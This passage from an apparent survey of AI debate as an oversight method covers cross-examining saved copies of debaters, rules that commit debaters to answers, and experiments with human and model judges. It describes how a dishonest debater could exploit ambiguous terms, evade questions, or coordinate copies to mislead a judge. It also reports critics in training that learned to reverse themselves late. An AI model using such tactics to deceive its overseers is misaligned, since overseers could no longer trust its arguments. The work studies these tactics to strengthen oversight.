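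Repeated questioning also puts honest debaters at risk. If an honest debater's copies misstate something 1% of the time, an opponent who asks the same question ten times has an almost 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of getting at least one misstatement. The opponent chooses which reply to show, so the judge may never learn about the nine correct ones. That one misstatement could lose the honest debater the debate, because a debater caught in a clear lie should lose. Showing the judge every reply would reduce this risk but take more of the judge's time.

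An honest debater may also have good reason to use a term in two senses. One commenter on Barnes and colleagues' write-up imagined a correct argument in which x means 2 at one point and 4 at another, because the debater squared it in between. The commenter thought showing the judge the context would probably resolve this. That seems right for a short calculation, but the judge would have to follow the change through the earlier rounds, which is work that recursion is partly meant to spare them.

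The penalty for evasion is the weakest part of the argument. In the team's example, the honest debater asks whether a claim C is true, and the copy replies that the question is badly framed. The honest debater can show the judge that reply, which should prevent the dishonest debater from building on C. But some questions really are badly framed, such as another commenter's example, "Are viruses alive?", which has no right answer because the definition of life is vague. An honest debater might have to decline that question too, and a judge who does not know the subject may not be able to tell a justified refusal from a dodge. A dishonest debater can also rephrase C, and the honest debater must then convince the judge that the two claims are the same.

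Barnes and colleagues called their case for serious ambiguity "hand-wavy" and thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the rule. They also worried that questioning could give a dishonest debater new ways to create confusion and force a draw.

### Whether one copy knows what another will answer

In the prime-number debate, the honest debater asked its question before choosing what to dispute. In a longer debate, it cannot ask about every word in advance. It may discover only several rounds later that a word's meaning matters, and the opponent's answer may show that it should have disputed the other half of the argument.

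Barnes and colleagues avoided this difficulty by assuming that both debaters are copies of one model and that each therefore knows everything the other knows. The honest debater then knows in advance how the dishonest debater would answer a question or, if the answers would vary, how often each would come up. It can choose the right half from the start and use cross-examination only to prove to the judge what the dishonest debater meant. In the million-bit example, it can plan its whole route to the faulty step without asking for a million bits.

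A commenter objected that copies of a model need not know the same things, because each might sensibly spend its effort on its own side of the debate. For example, if two copies raced to solve separate puzzles, each would concentrate on its own and wouldn't know what the other had worked out, even if it could see both puzzles and the other's thoughts.

The reply was that the debaters would share activations as well as weights. Weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training, and activations are the intermediate values it computes while processing a particular text. The developer might build one model with two output components, one for each debater, or more realistically use a single output component twice. According to the reply, there was considerable uncertainty about details like this, but less than about whether anything of this general kind would work. Barnes also told Filan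 in 2021 that the honest debater would know its opponent's planned answer because the two shared activations.

Sharing activations answers the objection about divided effort, because both sides then use the same computation. But this requirement is demanding, since two instances of a language model that receive different instructions and reason separately share only their weights. Developers who want the full benefit of cross-examination would have to build in the sharing of activations, while still giving the saved copy no information about what happened after its statement.

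Better prediction can also help the dishonest debater. When it writes an ambiguous claim, it may guess which half of the argument the honest debater will dispute. Its saved copy can make the same guess and choose the meaning that protects that half. The honest debater then has to anticipate this choice and dispute the other half. The dishonest debater therefore does best when its copies can coordinate on an answer the opponent cannot predict. This is one reason the team suspected the game has no stable strategy.

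One commenter proposed a version without saved copies. As soon as a debater suspects that the opponent is exploiting an ambiguity, it asks the current opponent what the words mean. If the answer shows that the debater has been attacking the wrong half, it abandons that line of attack and starts again on the other half. The opponent gains nothing by guessing how the debate will develop, because it already knows. The commenter thought this version was more secure, but it makes debates longer, and each restart uses some of the judge's attention.

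### Substitutes for human debaters

Nobody can save a copy of a person and question it later, so Barnes and colleagues needed rules for their experiments with people that would give debaters the same incentives without copying.

One substitute is backtracking. If a debater gets an unexpected answer, the debate returns to the round where the opponent made the statement. The opponent confirms what it meant, and both sides replay the debate from there. Suppose the honest debater assumes that "the iceberg" includes the air and spends two rounds disputing the increase in displacement. The dishonest debater then says it meant only the ice. The honest debater can go back and dispute the spill instead. Once a debate runs to the end without backtracking, each side must have correctly predicted every answer it wanted to use, which has the same effect as a commitment at the start.

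Backtracking depends on debaters acting in good faith, since a debater who is about to lose could keep sending the debate back. In principle, the number of replays could grow exponentially. Barnes and Christiano therefore asked debaters to tell each other in advance as much as possible about how they would answer. Their version lets a surprised debater return to the first use of the disputed term and change its answers and its choices about where to recurse.

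The other substitute uses two teams of two, Alice and Anna against Bob and Ben. Alice and Bob debate while Anna and Ben are out of the room. The debaters can write notes about what their statements mean, which both of them can see but the judge cannot. If Alice suspects that Bob has adjusted an answer to suit later events, she can challenge it. Ben then reads the debate and the notes only up to the original statement and answers the same question. Next, Anna reads the whole debate and both answers, without knowing who gave which, and guesses which is Ben's. If she is right, Alice's team wins the debate. Anna should easily pick out Bob's answer if it fits the later argument suspiciously well.

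Barnes and colleagues had not tested this method when they published it, and commenters soon found problems. Anna can guess correctly half the time without reading anything. If Alice thinks she has only a 20% chance of persuading the judge, a groundless challenge raises her chance of winning to 50%, even if a wrong guess loses her the debate. One commenter called this a fatal flaw, because a groundless challenge should have almost no chance of success.

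A challenge also passes information to a teammate. Anna reads the whole debate, whereas Ben sees only the part before the disputed statement. If Alice has given conflicting answers, she could challenge Bob so that Anna learns which answer to support later. She loses nothing by doing this if the rules cancel a challenge whenever Bob and Ben give identical answers. If each debate were limited to one challenge, a dishonest team could also make a pointless one early and leave the honest team with none.

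The same commenter suggested replacing the guess with a yes-or-no question. Bob answers it, Ben answers it from the notes, and Alice wins if their answers differ. Anna isn't involved, so blind guessing no longer helps and she learns nothing from the challenge. But Alice could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest people might well disagree, such as a more sophisticated version of the question about a tree falling in an empty forest. If honest teammates agree on such questions 90% of the time, Alice wins 10% of debates just by asking one.

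Bob and Ben could also agree to answer "yes" to everything. The commenters considered reversing the wording at random, so that one partner hears "Is the animal a dog?" and the other hears "Is the animal not a dog?". They also noted that Alice could phrase her question so that "yes" helps her own case. Another objection was that yes-or-no answers reveal less. If Bob answers "dog" and Ben answers "canine", a person can see that the difference probably does not matter, and making that judgement was part of Anna's role. Open questions can also catch a player in a guessing game who keeps changing the secret word to fit the answers already given, because Ben can name the same word as Bob only if Bob chose one and wrote it down.

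The version that Barnes and Christiano described in December 2020 drops the challenge and the guess. When a debater asks a question, the opponent's teammate, who has seen the debate only up to the original statement, answers it directly. This rewards the main debater for writing clear notes and prevents anyone from winning by blind guessing. Obscure questions remain a problem because the teammate is a different person working from notes. A mismatch may mean that the debater lied or only that the teammate misunderstood. A saved copy of a model would be much less likely to misunderstand its own sentence.

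The evidence from these human debates consists of worked cases and the researchers' impressions. Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination seemed to help in practice and looked promising in several examples. In 2021 Barnes told Filan that it was the rule she was most pleased with, and she listed ambiguity among the problems the team thought it had fixed by changing the format. The team did not publish judges' accuracy with and without the rule. The iceberg and prime-number cases show that one well-chosen question can defeat a simple equivocation, but the researchers already knew where the equivocation was. Backtracking also relied on the cooperation of the debater whose job was to deceive the judge, and a model that had learned to win by any available means would have no reason to cooperate.

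## Committing to answers in advance

Questioning a saved copy of a debater commits the debater to what it meant by a statement. Simpler rules bind a debater to what it said, before it knows how its opponent will use the statement. A debater may have to name its answer before the debate starts, give its opening statement at the same time as its opponent, treat any claim it concedes as settled, or write out its whole argument before its opponent attacks it.

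In the original game, Irving and colleagues had debaters name their answers at the start. In their vacation example, Alice chooses Alaska and Bob chooses Bali. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was enough to defeat her first answer. If a debater could change its answer whenever it was losing, its opponent would have to defeat every possible destination in turn, and the debate would no longer be short.

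A commitment can also narrow what a debater may dispute. In another of their examples, Alice says that a proof thousands of pages long is wrong and that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake. Bob replies that the lemma follows from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. By calling the lemma the first mistake, Alice has accepted everything before it, including the theorem and the definition, so she can dispute only the step from them to the lemma.

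### Naming a digit before revealing pixels

Irving and colleagues measured the effect of naming an answer in a game that uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Both debaters see the image, but the judge does not. One argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They take turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge has seen four or six. They can reveal only pixels that contain ink, and they cannot lie about a pixel's value, but the dishonest debater can pick pixels that make the image look like a different digit.

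The judge was a small neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from randomly chosen inked pixels. It was right 48.2% of the time with four random pixels and 59.4% with six. In place of trained debaters, a search program chose each pixel by trying 10,000 continuations of the game against the judge, so the experiment approximates debaters who know the judge's weaknesses very well.

The researchers played the game under two rules. With commitment, each debater named its digit at the start, and the judge compared only its scores for those two digits. Without commitment, the judge picked the highest-scoring of all ten digits, and the dishonest debater won if the judge picked any wrong digit. The table gives the honest debater's win rate.

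| Pixels | Who moves first | Without commitment | With commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Dishonest debater | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Dishonest debater | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment helped a great deal, even though the dishonest debater could choose any lie. For each image, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and gave the dishonest debater the win if any of the nine lies succeeded. The repeated attempts gave it more chances to benefit from noise in the search, so the researchers averaged three runs for each lie. Without that correction, the honest debater did slightly worse, averaging 83.8% with four pixels and 87.7% with six.

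A dishonest debater has an easier game if it hasn't committed to an answer, because it needs only some wrong digit to survive what the honest debater reveals, not one particular digit. Suppose the true digit is a 4, the pixels revealed so far would also fit a 7 or a 9, and the honest debater has one turn left. It can reveal a pixel that rules out the 7 or one that rules out the 9. If the dishonest debater has named 9, the honest debater knows which pixel to reveal. If the dishonest debater has named nothing, it can wait and then push the judge towards whichever wrong digit remains.

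Commitment also made the order of play matter less. Without it, moving second raised the honest debater's win rate by 17.4 percentage points with four pixels and 14.1 points with six. With commitment, moving second raised it by only about three points. The second player has the advantage because it can respond to the other's last pixel, but a dishonest debater benefits less from this when it has already named its digit.

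Debate beat random pixels with or without commitment. With six pixels, debate without commitment raised accuracy from 59.4% to 74.4%, and commitment added almost 15 more percentage points. With four pixels, most of the gain came from commitment. In the committed game, the judge compared only two digits at a time, but the test was no easier because the honest debater had to beat all nine lies. If the same pixels appeared in all nine games, the true digit would have to score highest of the ten, just as it does with random pixels. The honest debater gained because it could choose its pixels to suit each lie.

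The lies that succeeded in the committed game were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. For example, debaters easily persuaded the judge that a 5 was an 8. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest debater couldn't show a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

The game has an advantage over arguments in words because "9" has only one meaning. Barnes and colleagues considered precommitment as an early remedy for evasive debaters, but it ran into the ambiguity problem.

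### Speaking at the same time

Even when both debaters have named their answers, the last to speak can make a bold claim knowing that nobody will reply. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied this advantage in a mathematical model inspired by the pixel game. Two debaters simultaneously each name a number between 0 and 1 as their answer, then take turns revealing true facts to a judge who has time for only a limited number. Each debater does better the closer the judge's final estimate is to its own answer and the further it is from its opponent's. If both play as well as possible, the debater who speaks second gains, on average, the difference between the two answers. With answers of 0.3 and 0.7, the second speaker gains an average of 0.4, whichever answer it named.

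In an extreme case, every switch in a long row is on, and two debaters argue over whether the number of switches that are on is odd or even. The judge believes that almost every switch is off, and there is no time to reveal them all. Each time a debater reveals another switch that is on, the judge confidently changes its mind. Although both debaters committed to their answers, neither committed to an argument, so the last speaker can get whichever verdict it wants by either revealing one more switch or mentioning something irrelevant.

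Irving and colleagues suggested having both debaters write at the same time, each seeing only the earlier rounds. Carro and colleagues ran their 2026 debates this way, with three turns per debater and at most 100 words per turn. They also swapped the order of the two sides' arguments, because judges may favour an argument for its position on the page. Simultaneous turns treat the debaters equally, but Irving and colleagues warned that this may make the game noisier and harder to learn. A debater may no longer have a single best move and may need to be unpredictable, as in rock-paper-scissors.

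Treating the debaters equally does not make the verdict more accurate. In the switches example, simultaneous final turns would force each debater to guess whether the other was about to reveal a switch, so the verdict would depend on luck. Kovařík and Carey were less worried that a large advantage from speaking order would be unfair, since designers can fix that by randomising the order, than that it would signal an unreliable debate. If reversing the order changes the result a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. Designers who use only simultaneous turns cannot detect this problem by reversing the order, so it makes sense to run some debates in both orders.

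### What a concession settles

A debater can also commit itself by conceding a point or leaving it unchallenged. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal only one pixel to the judge per debate. If Alice described the colour of a pixel falsely, Bob could reveal that pixel and win. If he kept his pixel, he was in effect admitting that she was right, because he could easily have disproved a false description. Alice might say that a small rectangle is centred on the cat's green eye, and Bob might answer that it is a blade of grass beside a dog. Alice could then point out that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. In informal play, the researchers found it extremely difficult to lie.

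An objection in an ordinary argument is seldom so decisive. Barnes and colleagues made agreement between the debaters decisive by having the judge assume that one of them is completely honest, so any claim both accept counts as true. If both are lying, agreement shows only that neither expects to gain by disputing the claim. For instance, if the judge holds a common misconception, both debaters may choose not to challenge it.

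The rules also told the judge what to infer when a debate ended early because the debaters had conceded every objection. The judge was to assume that each conceded objection would probably have been accepted if the debaters had argued about it, and that the remaining claims had no obvious objection the judge would probably have accepted. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure these instructions were wrong, because debaters have other reasons to object and to concede.

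They gave the example of a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning, who gains from any objection with a better chance than that of succeeding. Suppose it raises an objection that would succeed 15% of the time if challenged. The honest debater would win 85% of the time by challenging it and 88% of the time by conceding, so the honest debater should concede. This raises the dishonest debater's chance of winning from 10% to 12%, and the judge has instructions to treat the objection as probably right even though it was probably wrong.

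If the judge follows those instructions, the honest debater will lose much more than two percentage points by conceding, so it will challenge the objection after all. Concessions will then become rarer, and the judge should interpret them differently. The right interpretation depends on when debaters concede, which in turn depends on how the judge will interpret a concession. Barnes and colleagues had not resolved this circularity. The rules also don't penalize a weak objection, except that it uses up some of the debater's 250 characters.

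Barnes and colleagues also worried that a judge who assumes one debater is honest may not reward a dishonest one for lying less. One commenter thought that competition between the debaters might reward this anyway. If a judge rules against the first debater caught lying, the debater who lies more often will usually be caught first. For example, if one debater has a 30% chance of being caught in each round and the other has a 10% chance, the first loses about 79% of the debates in which one is caught before the other. The commenter added that this depends on how much judges care about lies on minor points, because a debater caught lying about a minor point will argue that it is irrelevant.

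Binding debaters to their earlier statements can also give them a reason to defend honest mistakes. Irving and colleagues considered treating each step of the debate as a separate pair of debaters, rewarded only for their own statements. A debater at step seven would then have no reason to defend an error made at step two. However, the judge would have to grade statements made partway through an argument, which can be harder than judging the outcome, just as an amateur can see who won a game of Go but may not know which moves were mistakes.

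### Writing out the whole argument

A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's December 2020 update proposed a stricter rule, under which both debaters would begin by writing out their full arguments in language the judge can understand, and then read each other's. During the debate, they could quote short passages from the opponent's text. The honest debater would look for a contradiction or an unsupported statement. If it quoted a statement as unsupported, the dishonest debater would have to answer with the sentences that supported it.

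This works well on the 1,024-step computation, where the dishonest debater made its mistake at step 700. The written argument would list every state of the machine. The honest debater could quote states 699 and 700 without any halving, and the judge would need to check only that step. The dishonest debater could not change a state once the honest debater had chosen where to attack.

Barnes agreed that the proposal works, but only when the argument is short enough for the debaters to write it all down. At 250 characters per state, the list for 1,024 steps would take about 256,000 characters. A million steps would take 250 million, whereas recursion would need only about 20 midpoints. The original hope for debate was that a short exchange could settle a question whose full argument nobody could write out. Requiring a full write-up rules out such questions and restricts debate to a smaller class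 of problems, which complexity theorists call MA. Barnes still thought the proposal was close to how people would run debates in practice.

When an argument is short enough to write out in full, doing so has another benefit, because a debater with time to write every line also has time to check every line of its opponent's text. Writing the argument out helps less with ambiguity. If the text says that "the iceberg's displacement increases" without defining the phrase, quoting it accurately does not settle whether the displacement includes the air. The honest debater could object to the missing definition, but every definition makes the text longer.

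Irving and colleagues had proposed something similar for answers too long for a judge to read, such as a 100-page report on economic policy. The debaters choose their reports at the start and then reveal small parts of either one as they argue. This commits each debater to the text of its answer but not to the reasons for it, which may be far longer than the report.

### Barring new arguments from the last speech

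Debates over one proposed solution often commit only the proposer to an answer. Kenton and colleagues told a judge who read only the proposer's side to rule solely on the proposer's original solution, and to reject any solution that relied on an advanced theorem without proving it, since the proposer might have invented the theorem. The critic has no solution to defend, and if it also speaks last, it can save its main objection for the end. In one training experiment, critics learned to agree with the proposer at first and then reverse themselves.

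*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 post by a former competitive debater, proposes borrowing a rule from American policy debate, in which two teams of two compete. Each speaker first gives a constructive speech of eight or nine minutes, in which they may introduce arguments, and later gives a shorter rebuttal, in which they may only continue existing arguments. Judges ignore new arguments in rebuttals. The team defending the proposition speaks last because it has the burden of proof. The post reports no tests of the proposal on AI debaters.

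Two debate researchers who had been successful competitive debaters replied sceptically. David Africa thought researchers could learn more from human contests about how debate fails than about how to make it work. For example, debaters learn to speak very fast or misuse impressive phrases because judges reward it. He also argued that extra roles and rules need a strong justification, because they make a format harder to analyse and may weaken training by self-play. Ethan Elasky, who had compared debate with open consultancy, pointed out that human debaters must fit their whole argument into the constructive speeches, so a rule designed for such debates has the same length limit as a full write-up.

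Elasky suggested a more precise version for free-text debates. Each side would have to make its full case in its first speech, and any later argument would have to respond directly to something new. A critic could not wait until its last speech to announce a fatal error it could have raised earlier. He also thought simultaneous speeches would help, because neither side could see the other's last speech before writing its own. Without the rule on new arguments, though, both sides could still save their best points for the end. He added that designers who want critics to concede when a solution is right will have to reward concessions, which the proposer-and-critic format does not do.

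Either version relies on the judge to recognise a new argument. A critic might first say that step 4 of a proof is unjustified, then say in the last speech that it divides by zero. A strict judge would ignore the second statement and might accept a false proof. If judges allowed it, critics would learn to open with vague complaints about every step and decide at the end what they had meant. The post suggested testing such a format alongside a simpler one.

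## What questioning added in experiments

Strict cross-examination lets a debater question a saved copy of its opponent. Most published experiments on questioning instead had the judge question the debaters, or had one model question another outside a debate.

### Judges who question the debaters

In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran in 2023, the judge could write up to 750 characters after each round to ask a question, explain how they read the evidence or demand that a debater address a point. The judge also gave a probability for each answer, which the debaters could see. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges, and they completed 154 debates and 96 consultancies. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. If a judge already gave the correct answer 80%, another round improved their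 score only if it raised that probability above about 83%.

Consultancies ran longer than debates, with an average of 4.0 rounds of questioning compared with 2.7 rounds of debate, but judges learned less from them. A round of consultancy gave the judge only 0.01 bits of information, compared with 0.09 for a round of debate. Careful questioning sometimes drew the right evidence out of a dishonest consultant, but dishonest human consultants still deceived their judges 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues expected questioning to work less well against more skilled experts.

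GPT-4 was much worse at lying. Judges who questioned it were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. The researchers suggested that a judge who catches the model making an obviously false claim, or gets it to argue well for the other answer, has strong evidence that its answer is wrong. An honest consultant gives the judge no equally strong evidence that its answer is right, so the judge may continue to doubt it.

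These results don't measure what the questions contributed, because judges could ask them in both formats. The ten-point gap between debate (84%) and consultancy (74%) comes from adding an opponent. In earlier experiments on the same set of reading questions, judges could not ask anything, and debate did not significantly help them. But those debates also stopped after at most one refutation, and the judges could skim the story for 90 seconds, so the lack of questions from judges is only one possible explanation.

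*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) directly compared debates with and without comments from the judge, using the same kind of reading task. GPT-4 Turbo played both debaters, and a second model chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each speech. Debates lasted three rounds. In the static version, a person read the finished transcript and chose an answer. In the interactive version, the person could also comment after each round, for example to ask for a clarification or direct a question to one debater.

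The 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, and their accuracy was identical in static and interactive debates. Khan and colleagues found the identical accuracy surprising, since questions let judges steer the debate towards whatever they are most unsure about. But with roughly 240 verdicts in each of the four conditions, the experiment could have missed a true difference of five percentage points in either direction.

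The wrong verdicts in debates suggest why questions helped so little. In 67% of them, the honest debater used evidence badly, usually by choosing poor quotations when the story contained a decisive one. A judge who has not read the story cannot ask for that specific passage. The honest debater failed to address a judge's question in only 5% of the wrong verdicts, although about half of the debates gave judges no chance to ask one.

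Both versions of consultancy included questions. In the static version, GPT-4 Turbo questioned the consultant and a person read the transcript, while in the interactive version the person asked the questions. Khan and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. When a consultant offers no evidence against its own answer, the judge cannot tell whether it is hiding some or none exists.

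When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo question the debaters, on a larger set of 400 questions, accuracy fell for every model they used as the final judge. In consultancy, by contrast, model judges became more accurate as the rounds went on. The researchers guessed that a judge who keeps seeing a consultant questioned defers to it less; in a debate, the opponent already gives the judge reasons to doubt.

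Poor questions may explain part of the harm. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) tested how well models can imitate the questions that US Supreme Court justices ask lawyers. Human raters often described a simulator built on Gemini 2.5 Pro as too cooperative towards the lawyer. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, frequently mistook which side the lawyer represented, and Llama 3.3 70B often asked questions from several turns earlier. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may ask better questions.

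Later debate research has mostly confirmed that having an opponent helps, but it has not re-examined whether questions do. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debate raised human judges' accuracy on COVID-19 claims by 6.9 percentage points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), which tested models on questions with no agreed answer, used only static debate and cited the earlier results as its reason. The finding that judges' questions add nothing therefore still rests largely on one experiment with GPT-4 Turbo.

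A judge who asks questions also risks letting the expert choose the subject, because each answer influences what the judge asks next. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes limiting this influence by having the person accept a claim only if it passes a set of checks, each with a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through. If that limit is 10% for each of three checks and their errors are independent, a false claim has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing all three, however persuasive the conversation was.

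### One model examining another

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) borrowed cross-examination from the courtroom to find factual errors. One model, the examinee, answers a factual question with a claim. A second model, the examiner, writes questions about the claim. After reading the answers, it may ask follow-up questions for up to five turns, and then it declares the claim correct or incorrect. Neither model can look anything up. The examiner is often the same model as the examinee with different instructions, so it doesn't need to know more than the examinee.

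In their opening example, the examinee claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife was, and whether Hera has any connection with marriage. The examinee now names Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and describes Hera as the goddess of marriage and Zeus's wife. The examiner asks for more about Hymenaeus and then rejects the original claim.

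Cohen and colleagues scored the examiner on recall, the share of false claims it rejected, and precision, the share of rejected claims that were false. On LAMA, a collection of simple facts, about 202 of every 1,000 claims by GPT-3 were false. When GPT-3 examined each claim three times and the majority decided, it rejected about 195 claims, of which 157 were false, for a recall of 78% and a precision of 81%. Asking GPT-3 whether it was sure caught only about 36 of the 202. Rejecting claims to which GPT-3 had assigned a low probability caught 86% of the false claims, but over 60% of the claims rejected this way were true.

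The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one figure out of 100, for GPT-3 on four sets of questions.

| Method | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking "Are you sure?" | 28.9 | 31.8 | 32.3 | 34.8 |
| Examination without follow-up questions | 73.7 | 71.1 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| One examination with follow-up questions | 74.1 | 72.1 | 68.5 | 72.2 |
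| Majority of three examinations | 79.3 | 77.2 | 78.0 | 76.4 |

Cohen and colleagues concluded that follow-up questions matter a great deal, but most of the gain they cited came from examining the claim three times. The score on Natural Questions fell from 78.0, the result of a vote of three examinations, to 68.3 when they removed the questions. A single examination with follow-up questions scored 68.5, almost the same as one without. The questions did contribute indirectly, because the researchers varied them at random to make the three examinations differ.

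*Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) questions a model about its explanation of its answer. The program breaks the original question and the explanation into short statements, each with a subject, a verb and an object. It then turns the statements that connect to one of the possible answers into yes-or-no questions. It also works out which reply would agree with the explanation, and counts a different reply as an inconsistency.

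One example comes from a set of questions designed to reveal social bias. At a charity dinner, a Jewish guest is donating items for auction and a Sikh guest is handing out flyers, and the question is who is giving. The model explains that the Jewish guest is giving items and the Sikh guest is giving information, then chooses the Sikh guest. The program asks whether donating items implies giving them, and expects "yes" because the explanation described the donor as giving items. It also asks "Is donating items giving?" and expects "no" because the model did not choose the donor. No consistent reply can match both expectations, so the contradiction was already in the explanation.

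People rated the questions on whether they made sense, could expose a contradiction and came with the right expected reply. The best version of the program produced 40 questions, of which 18 (45.0%) earned top marks from at least two of three raters. A language model writing questions without this procedure earned them for 23 of 60 (38.3%), a difference that could be due to chance. The program also failed to produce a usable question 30.0% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the language model alone. The ratings don't measure how many wrong answers the questions exposed. Villa and colleagues warned that a consistent explanation may still misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

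### Guesses and settled errors

Questioning catches guesses because they can change when the model is asked again. A model that does not know when a bridge opened may say 1932 in one conversation and 1936 in the next. But a model that has firmly learned the wrong year will repeat it as consistently as one that has learned the right year.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It always answers 60 of them correctly, always gives the same wrong answer to 16, and picks one of four options at random for the other 24. About 18 of the random guesses are wrong, so 34 of the 100 answers are false. An examiner then asks each question three more times in separate conversations and accepts the original answer only if all three new ones match it. A guess passes with probability (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, so the examiner rejects nearly all of them. It accepts about 76 answers, including the 16 that are consistently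 wrong. The share of false answers falls from 34% to 21%, and asking each question a hundred times would still leave it at about 21%.

Asking about related facts can do better, because an error may contradict something else the model would say. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, the examinee answers that an octahedron has eight corners, when it has six. Asked again, it repeats the number and adds that three edges meet at each corner. Both figures are correct for a cube. Since each edge joins two corners, they imply 12 edges, which is also the correct number for an octahedron.

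A question about faces might expose the error. For any solid of this kind, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. If the examinee correctly says that an octahedron has eight faces, the sum is 8 − 12 + 8 = 4, and the examiner has found a contradiction. If the examinee has confused the two solids completely, it will say six faces, the sum will be 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and its answers will be consistent.

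Cohen and colleagues closely read 96 examinations. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had given at least one false answer during questioning. They suggested that the model may have learned a set of false facts that agree with each other.

A dishonest debater poses a different problem, because it may know the truth and choose lies that fit together. The closest test in *LM vs LM* used claims that the researchers had told a model to make false. With a vote of three examinations, GPT-3 rejected 76% to 99% of these claims, depending on the question set, and ChatGPT rejected 87% to 99%. But every claim in this test was false, so an examiner that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The examinee was also told only to answer questions about its claim and gained nothing by protecting the lie, whereas a debater rewarded for winning would have a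 reason to protect it.

### Debaters who question each other

No published experiment appears to have compared judges' accuracy with and without questions between debaters. The OpenAI team used the rule with people but did not report accuracy with or without it. Liu and colleagues modelled their 2026 debates on Public Forum and Lincoln-Douglas, two American school formats in which opponents question each other, but their debates had six speeches and no time for questions.

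The nearest controlled comparison is *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which replaced adversarial debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, the weakest judge was 6.3% more accurate on average with this procedure than with debate, while two stronger judges did worse with it, by 3.7% and 2.8%. The paper's explanation is that weak judges find an agreed conclusion easier to check than two sophisticated opposing cases, while strong judges learn something from the conflict. An experiment with a second pair of experts could not test this because the judges' abilities did not differ enough. The procedure changed the debaters' goal as well as how they interacted, so the comparison cannot show what questions would add to an adversarial debate. It does suggest that a new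 rule may help some judges and hurt others, depending on how strong they are.

A direct test would run the same debates under three rules. In the first, debaters could not ask questions but would get as many extra words for argument as questioning adds, so that length alone could not explain any difference. In the second, they could question the current opponent, who has read the whole debate. In the third, they would question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment of the disputed statement. Comparing the first two would show whether questioning helps, and comparing the last two would show whether it helps more when the one answering has not seen the later debate.

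A test that used only stories with verified quotations could miss the benefit of questioning, because the quotations leave a debater little room to shift what it means. A better test would include false arguments that depend on a word with two meanings, like "the iceberg" in OpenAI's physics debates, as well as false arguments that do not. If the theory is right, questioning saved copies of a debater should help most with the ambiguous arguments. The experimenters would also need to count how often honest debaters contradict their own copies, since opponents can use those contradictions too.

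Debaters would need practice under each rule. An untrained model may never exploit an ambiguity, which would make cross-examination look useless. If a model trained without questions is suddenly questioned, it might perform very badly, making cross-examination look better than it is. The test would also need about 900 independent verdicts under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%. That is almost as many as Khan and colleagues collected for all four of their conditions together.

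### How far the results reach isolated copies

Khan and colleagues found that judges' questions made no difference, but this is weak evidence against strict cross-examination. Their judges had not read the story and had to guess where the weak point was, whereas an opposing debater may know. Every question also went into the shared transcript, so the debaters answered knowing everything that had happened, while strict cross-examination withholds that knowledge from the debater who answers.

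*LM vs LM* is encouraging on a narrower point, because repeating an examination exposed more errors than a single examination did. This fits the idea that separate copies of a model will disagree when they have no settled belief to base their answers on. Within each examination, however, the examinee could see its claim and its earlier answers, so it could try to stay consistent with them. Its errors were also mostly honest mistakes, so the experiment cannot show how copies would behave if they all had the same reason to lie.

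A contradiction between a debater and its copy may also be hard to interpret. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that questioning is often enough to tell whether a model believes something in a particular context, provided its answers stay the same when the questions are rephrased. But a model can behave as if it had different beliefs in two contexts that look alike, and a model told to adopt another identity may take on that identity's beliefs instead of lying about its own. This is a particular problem for the version in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which erases the opponent's memory of the debate before questioning it. Without the debate in its context, the model may no longer be playing the same role, and its answer may differ for that reason alone. A copy saved just after the disputed statement still has the same instructions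 and the debate up to that point, so if it contradicts the debater, a change of role is a less likely explanation.

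## Proofs about recursion and cross-examination

Experiments with people and current models cannot show what debate could achieve between perfect debaters. Complexity theorists can study that case by modeling the judge as a computer program. They count a program as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, *n*. On a 100-bit question, a program that takes *n*² steps finishes in 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, far more than any computer could complete.

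### What a fast judge can decide with help

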